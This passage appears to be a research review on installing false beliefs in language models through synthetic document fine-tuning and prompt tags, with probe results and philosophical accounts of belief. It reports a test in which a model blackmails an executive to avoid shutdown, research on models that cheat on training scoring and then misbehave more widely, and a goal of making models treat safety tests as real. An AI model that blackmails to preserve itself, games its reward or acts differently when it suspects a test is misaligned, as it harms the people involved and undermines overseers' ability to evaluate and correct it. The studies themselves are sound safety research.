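A model might use a false fact in a task to comply with its training or its prompt, then drop the fact as soon as someone questions it. Locate-and-edit methods often fail this way in conversation. Slocum and colleagues asked open-ended questions about each fact, then repeated them under three kinds of pressure.

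In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced agreement with the false facts only slightly in the document-trained models but greatly in the prompted models. The test puts the prompted models at a disadvantage because their prompt contains both the original instruction and the order to ignore it. When asked about the vote in Kansas, the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly answered that it had failed.

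In another test, the model had to find what was false in a text that agreed with the edited fact. The document-trained model in the Kansas example found fault with a detail about a six-week abortion ban and again concluded that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the false claim and gave the true result, which was that 59% of voters opposed the amendment.

The last kind of pressure was a four-turn debate in which Claude Sonnet 4 tried to talk the model out of the false fact. Except on egregious facts, the document-trained models usually kept defending it, often by citing details from the invented world. In the published Kansas debate, however, Claude mostly argued that such a narrow margin could hardly have had such swift legal effects, and never told the document-trained model that voters had rejected the amendment. A model can maintain its position in this kind of debate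 just by being good at explaining things.

When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true events, the document-trained models' agreement with the false facts fell substantially, more than it did in response to argument. But when the search returned the false account, the unedited model also largely accepted it. The models seem to trust search results whether they are true or false, so the drop doesn't show that the edits were shallow. The drop still matters for tasks, because a model that looks up cake recipes before writing the oven software will read "350°F" many times.

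Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the document-trained models were only role-playing. They prompted an unedited model to act as if a false fact were true, then placed it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and for events before the end of the training data, it used the false fact much less often than the document-trained models did. A role-playing model would be expected to drop the false fact when someone could get hurt, but the document-trained models mostly kept using it.

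Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers installed six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They varied the length of the reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model began to repeat itself. It switched between the true and the false version in at most 10% of its reasoning texts. In one about cakes, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training doesn't teach models to question what they already treat as true. If so, future training methods could change the result.

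### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Under the real law of gravity, the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them. One of the egregious facts replaces the square with a cube:

$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2} \quad\rightarrow\quad F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^3}$$

Under the false cubic law of gravity, doubling the distance would divide the force by eight instead of four. After synthetic document fine-tuning, the model used this law to solve physics problems. The law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the model was shown a text that stated the cubic law and asked what was wrong with it, it correctly identified the law as false.

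If a student asked this model to calculate an orbit and then to check the work, the model could therefore get the calculation wrong and then correctly object to it. A test with only one of these requests would give a clear but misleading result.

The request for a critique probably causes much of the change. It implies that the text contains an error, so the model has to find the least credible claim, and the cubic law conflicts with much of the physics that the edit left intact. A calculation does not require this comparison. Other results fit this explanation. The model was sometimes better at finding the false claim when told that a different model had written the text. When Slocum and colleagues showed the document-trained models full descriptions of both worlds and asked which was more likely to be real, the models mostly rejected the egregious facts. Adding a persuasive system prompt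 to a document-trained model significantly weakened the edit for egregious facts, although it should have strengthened it.

Document-trained models agreed with the false facts about as often on short two-option questions as in open-ended answers, so on average they didn't show the gap that Gu and colleagues call surface compliance. The original answer alone wasn't enough to bring back the original fact, but a full account of the real world often was.

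### Looking inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. They trained the standard probe on 200 statements that put something in a correct or incorrect category. For example, a true statement would class a Colombian airline as a company, and a false one might class it as a plant. They then applied this probe to the false facts and their true counterparts. For most facts, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false, in both the document-trained and the prompted models.

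The prompted models passed this probe but stopped affirming many of the same facts under pressure, so a "true" reading doesn't predict whether a model will keep affirming a fact.

A stricter experiment used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers installed 20 false and 20 true facts in the same way and added 20 facts that the model already knew. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one, so the probes could learn to recognise installed falsehoods in particular. The probes detected most of the installed falsehoods, but missed all five false events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it.

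The probe may have detected the style of the synthetic documents as well as their falsehood, so the difference it found doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the edited facts. These documents contain many more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on features linked to what is normal or unusual.

### Edits that reach the answers but not the tasks

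Other researchers have had less success getting synthetic documents to influence tasks. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), document training reliably changed a model's answers to direct questions, but the new belief often did not show in tasks. The researchers dropped the masked tag and the web pages to make the fact more available. They argue that the tag works partly as a trigger, so the model uses the fact less when the tag is absent. Slocum and colleagues had found little loss from using the tag and the web pages, but they also trained on about twice as much text per fact.

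In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the model's attitude in answers to direct questions but not its behaviour in tasks. An attitude to farming is less useful for deciding what to do in a given task than a baking temperature is, which may explain some of the difference.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a new belief would affect later training. Models that learn to cheat on the scoring of their training tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, perhaps because they associate cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable. The models then described it favourably, but still began to misbehave more widely when they learned to cheat. Telling them during that later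 training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add new associations predictably but do not easily override existing ones, which fits the trouble Slocum and colleagues had with egregious facts.

### One model for any fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every fact. This is a problem for researchers who want to study how a model behaves when it treats a false claim as true, such as the claim that a safety test is a real situation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one model to accept whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt.

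The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote documents for them. In training, each document followed a tag that stated its fact, so the model learned to continue as if the tag were true. Some tags stated true facts, to keep the model from treating the tag as a sign of falsehood. The model also learned to ignore the tag when it didn't matter, by training on ordinary requests with an empty or irrelevant tag. The researchers then tested the model on facts it had never seen.

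A response counts as belief only if it acts on the fact and never cites the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. A response containing "The provided facts state that..." fails. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. After the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added only about ten percentage points. An appendix gives lower rates for responses that don't cite the prompt, about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000, so the main figures may include some responses that do. On facts from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

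Some of this improvement is a change in whether the model cites the prompt when it acts on the fact. In a smaller experiment, the untrained model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of its responses but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The gap was wider for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which after training acted on the facts about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of its responses.

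Qwen3-8B had mixed results on the tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. On implications and estimates, it came close to models trained on documents about the one fact, except for events after the end of its training data. In tasks, it cited the prompt far more often than those models did. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using the fact without mentioning its source. The model cited the prompt less after that, but they point out that it may simply have learned not to mention the tag.

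Some of their tasks also ask for the fact almost directly. In one, the tag names the film stock used for *The Godfather*, and the user wants a trivia question about which film stock gave the film its look. This is much easier than working out what a bakery spends on repairs from a baking temperature.

In the push-back test, the user twice insisted that reliable sources contradict the model. Across 80 facts, the untrained model stuck to the tagged fact in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after document training and 55% after reinforcement learning. Models trained on a single fact did better.

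Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represents the fact as false. They used a tool that translates a model's internal state into the words that state makes more likely, and counted words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" among the top ten. Just after a false fact in the tag, the untrained model averaged 0.534 such words and the trained model 0.013, about the same as after a true fact. But training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so it may have made the model less sensitive to false statements anywhere in its prompt. In the model without reinforcement learning, the count didn't predict which facts it would keep asserting when challenged.

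A first trial of the intended use failed. In a simulated office, Qwen3.6-27B could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. A tagged fact stating that the email account was real didn't clearly change its behaviour. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with the fact and 13 of 120 without it. It had rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, so there was little for the fact to correct.

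Training a model on documents about something false can also make it more likely to judge unrelated invented things to be real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented names, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real or fictional. The untrained model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. Models trained on documents about one false fact gave it 34.3%, and the model trained to accept tagged facts gave it 11.6%. Training did not change the models' confidence that real things were real.

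## What failure in a new format shows about belief

Researchers who test edits in new formats often want to know whether the model has changed its belief. When an edit fails, they tend to argue like this:

1. Anyone who believes something shows it in whatever form the question comes.
2. The edited model shows the new fact in some forms only.
3. So the edited model doesn't believe the new fact.

Gu and colleagues reason this way about surface compliance, where a model writes the new answer but doesn't pick it from a list. They conclude that such a model merely imitates the target answer and that its "internal beliefs" haven't changed. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the argument, because a model that doesn't believe the new fact may not believe the old one either. Both of the argument's premises are also doubtful.

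### Must a belief show in every form?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats believing something as having enough of the dispositions typical of that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when they want one, offer it to a thirsty guest and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. How many a person needs, and which ones, depends on why we are asking whether they believe it.

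One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school. She sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she would take back her agreement if such a word came to mind. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. Schwitzgebel calls cases like this in-between believing, and he thinks that once we have described Ellen's dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. She is confident of the rule in some situations and confident that it is false in others, which is different from being unsure about it.

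A model that writes "Rome" but picks "Paris" from a list is in a similar position. The list presents Paris to the model, much as an exception might come to Ellen's mind. The model has one disposition typical of believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and lacks another. We can say it believes the tower is in Rome if we only need short answers from it, but that description would mislead us if we want it to check other people's statements. Premise 1 is therefore too strong, since someone can believe a thing well enough for many purposes and still fail to show it in some form.

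Human experience doesn't tell us much about what else such a model will do. Schwitzgebel imagines that, as he forgets his old phone number, he will at some point be able to pick it out from a list of options but not recall it unaided. In surface compliance, the model can state the edited fact but can't pick it out from a list, and this pattern has no familiar human counterpart.

Some failures also have an excuse. A man who is stingy with his beer may not offer any to a guest, but he still believes it is in the fridge. Schwitzgebel gives no general rule for excuses, but he suggests asking how widely the failure is likely to spread and how much those situations matter. There might be an excuse if a model goes wrong only when it has to answer with a letter, but the excuse is much weaker if the model also books a train to Paris. But a test with lists alone would have given AlphaEdit too much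 credit. It did well in Gu and colleagues' test but failed on almost all of Gao and colleagues' questions that depended on the new fact, though the two tests used different models.

Many philosophers reject this account and hold that a belief is something stored in the mind that causes the behaviour. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts Schwitzgebel's "superficial" account with "deep" ones of this kind. Editing researchers who talk about overwriting a memory seem to assume a deep account. On that view, failure in a new format is only evidence about what the model has stored, rather than part of what it means to lack a belief, and the failure may have another cause.

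### A missing disposition or a weak skill

A model can fail in a new format because it lacks skill with that format. If it handles lettered options badly, it will sometimes pick the wrong one regardless of what it believes. Unedited models are also inconsistent across formats, so Premise 2 supports the conclusion only if the model does worse on the edited fact than it would on a genuine one.

The baseline is also unstable. When Gu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the prompt, their unedited model picked the new answer 17.6% of the time, down from 33.7%. This 16-point drop happened without any edit or relevant evidence, and it is much larger than UltraEdit's gain over the unedited model on the original test, which was less than four points.

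A fair comparison would test edited and genuine facts in the same formats and the same model. The genuine facts should be about as well known as the edited ones, and the model should write them just as reliably. They also need an equally plausible wrong answer, which is harder to find because the wrong option for an edited fact is the model's own earlier answer. Facts that changed during the period covered by the training data would be good candidates. For example, several years of news might include articles that call Theresa May the UK prime minister and later ones that give Boris Johnson that title. If a model trained on them writes "Johnson" but picks "May" as often as an edited model returns to its original answer, the gap would come from having learned two conflicting answers, and editing would be only one way to produce it.

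Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an edited fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They look at how widely the model uses the fact, how well the fact withstands challenges, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

### Four readings of a mixed record

Even if an edited fact does worse than comparable genuine facts, there are at least four ways to interpret the result. They predict different behaviour in formats that the researcher hasn't tried yet:

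| Reading | What to expect in other formats |
|---|---|
| The old belief persists, and "Rome" is mere output | The model relies on Paris wherever the prompt is unlike the one used for the edit, including in tasks that never ask for the city. When it fails to say "Rome", it says "Paris", not "Milan" or "not sure". |
| The belief has changed but is hard to express in some forms | The model plans trips to Rome and infers that the tower is in Italy. It fails mainly in formats where it also does badly on genuine facts, and clearer instructions help. |
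| The model has no settled belief | Small changes in wording or nearby text switch the answer between Rome, Paris and sometimes other cities, even within one format. |
| Belief talk does not fit | Facts that nobody has edited show similar gaps, and answers in one format are a poor guide to answers in another. |

The idea that the old belief persists fits cases where the original answer comes back, as it often did in Ma and colleagues' conversations. It doesn't fit their zsRE results, where the model edited with ROME mostly failed without returning to the original answer. If Gu and colleagues are right that models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose "uncertain" more often than the unedited model, the idea doesn't explain that result either, because a model with its old belief intact should choose "uncertain" no more often than before.

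Some evidence suggests that an edited model's belief can change but be hard to express in a new format. When prompts expressed doubt, most of ROME's edits worked again once Ma and colleagues had the model restate the question, so the new fact was often still available. This explanation is weaker for failures to choose the new answer from a list, because Gu and colleagues' unedited model could usually choose it when the prompt supported it.

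The model that calculates with an inverse-cube law of gravity and then calls the law false seems to have no settled belief about it. It might also be treating the law as a supposition, as a physics student does when working through a made-up problem. Slocum and colleagues found weak evidence of this in a smaller model, where a probe that could tell inserted falsehoods from true statements relied partly on a feature linked to hypothetical scenarios. For more plausible facts, their test with harmful consequences is evidence against this explanation.

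There is no reason to expect one interpretation to fit every edit. A single sentence inserted with ROME and a fact taught through 40,000 documents may leave a model in quite different states.

### Belief as a matter of degree

Some researchers measure how much a model believes something, rather than asking whether it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single hidden number could predict a model's answers to many different prompts. Their cases came from screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case, the model answered 16 prompts about one unknown, such as whether a given player was the werewolf. One prompt asked for a probability, two for a graded judgment and thirteen for a decision.

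The hidden number $z$ runs from 0 to 1. For a decision $j$ between two options, the chance that the model takes the option favoured by belief is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the prompt and stay the same from case to case, so each prompt has its own threshold of belief at which the model is equally likely to go either way.

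Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. A second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. Weak models' answers were much less predictable.

These experiments didn't involve edited facts, but the formula shows that surface compliance is compatible with a single degree of belief. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing "Rome" when $z = 0.3$ and a 50% chance of picking it from a list when $z = 0.7$, with $\beta = 4$ in both cases. At $z = 0.5$, it would write "Rome" 97% of the time and pick it 3% of the time. But these thresholds depend only on the format, so genuine facts with the same $z$ would have to show the same split. If they didn't, a single degree of belief couldn't explain the results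 for the edited fact.

Asking for a probability would also help. In this framework, the probability a model states should on average equal $z$, so the model in the example should give a probability of about 50% that the tower is in Rome. If the model is more like Ellen, it should give a high probability in one context and a low one in another. This check would work best on strong models. For the best ones, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers, but for weak models it predicted much less well. Many of the editing experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, so they may have tested for changes of belief in the models that are least well described as having beliefs.

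*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, takes the simpler approach of looking for beliefs that stay consistent across related questions. Larger models passed its consistency checks more often. To defend this approach, the paper cites Meng and colleagues' Eiffel Tower work as evidence that a model recalls and uses an encoded fact consistently across prompts. That work is a poor example, given the later results for ROME in articles and conversations.

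### What would a rational revision be?

We can only say that a model failed to revise its beliefs properly if we know what a proper revision would look like. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which would be problems even for a perfectly rational person. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no accepted way to decide which. If the Moon is made of cheese, it is similarly unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The park beside the Eiffel Tower raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

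An edit also gives a model a statement without a source, whereas someone who hears that Seattle's Space Needle is in London can ask who said so. On a Bayesian view, the right response to a new statement depends on how strong the evidence for it is, weighed against what a person already has reason to think. Hase and colleagues had to set the strength of the evidence themselves, so their tests count an edit either as 1,000 observations of the new statement or as just enough observations to make it at least 95% probable.

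Their counting rule shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a model has seen the tower placed in Paris 10,000 times and never in Rome, and there are no other options. If the edit counts as $n$ observations, then

$$P(\text{Rome}) = \frac{1+n}{2+n+10{,}000}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, the probability of Rome is only 9%, and reaching 95% takes about 190,000 observations. A rational reader who gave the edit modest weight would keep answering "Paris" in every format. Hase and colleagues point out that developers may want models to resist false claims from untrustworthy users. Returning to Paris when challenged therefore counts as a fault only because the experimenter has decided that the model should adopt the edit.

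Hase and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on 204 million tokens about an artificial world, so that they could compare the model's answers with correct ones. In this world, some properties make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model fitted to the same text supplied the right probabilities after each edit. The language model learned the edited statements perfectly. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question about the same subject, it got that answer right only 1% of the time.

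One edit gave Grace Stone Coates a new university. In the artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, because occupation there depends only on place of study and the Bayesian model gives no separate weight to sentences about her own occupation. Someone reading real biographies would be right to keep thinking she was a producer. The 1% result shows that the edit didn't spread as the rules of the artificial world required, but models trained on real text shouldn't always make the same inference.

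The language model was already incoherent before editing. Its error score on the consistency of sentences labelled true or false was 0.40, and rose to 0.52 afterwards. The model had only 83 million parameters, far fewer than the models in most editing experiments, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

When an edit fails to spread, they see three possible causes: the editing method, the model's general inability to keep its beliefs consistent, and its tendency to reproduce what the many people who wrote its training text would say. In the last case, it isn't clear whose belief the edit was supposed to change. A quiz question and a travel blog might lead the model to imitate different writers, only one of whom would now say the tower is in Rome. They also doubt that a few steps of training on one sentence would make a model do anything like revising its beliefs,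 because ordinary training never requires it to revise what it has learned in light of new information.

### Doubts about belief in language models

Some sceptics would reject the question. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. A sceptic can instead say that the edit changed which word is likely to follow a certain sentence, and that the letter after a list of options is a prediction about a different text. The two predictions need not agree, so a disagreement between them doesn't reveal a hidden belief. This description suits an edit that targets one sentence, but it is less satisfying for synthetic document fine-tuning, where the same false fact appears in program code and in languages that the training documents didn't use. Even there, as Smolin and Wilder concede about their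 own results, a sceptic can accept every successful prediction and still deny that the model believes anything.

Looking inside the model hasn't settled the question of belief. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two methods of reading beliefs from a model's internal states and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four criteria that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe that labels "The tower is in Rome" as true would not be enough if the model didn't use what the probe had found.

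Others think the sceptics' standard for belief is too strict. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) criticises arguments that try to debunk the idea that language models have minds. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), almost all the main theories of belief allow that language agents, systems that use a language model to pursue goals, can have beliefs. On one of these theories, from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. By that standard, an edited model's choice of train matters much more than how it completes a sentence. In a blog post, *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes a speaker who met an objection to the word "beliefs" by replying that people's reported beliefs may be inconsistent too.

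A compromise is to use a weaker word. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs". Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, proposes "belief*", with an asterisk, for a system that behaves as a believer would, whether or not it is conscious. A language model believes* something if it:

- consistently says so when asked directly
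- often says so when the fact is relevant to something else
- rarely denies it, claims ignorance of it or denies what plainly follows from it
- commonly draws the conclusions it supports
- keeps to it unless new evidence appears

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first said iron, then counted along the row and arrived at cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that models of that time didn't generally meet these conditions, though they came close for common knowledge such as the capital of France. An unedited model may therefore believe* that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If an edit makes it write "Rome" but pick "Paris", it may no longer meet the conditions for either city.

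All of this assumes that a single believer gave both answers. Chalmers suggests that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation, not to the model itself. If so, "Rome" in one conversation and "Paris" in another could come from two entities that disagree. Smolin and Wilder found some support for distinguishing them. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Separate runs still tended to resemble each other, as we would expect when they share the same weights, which most editing methods change.
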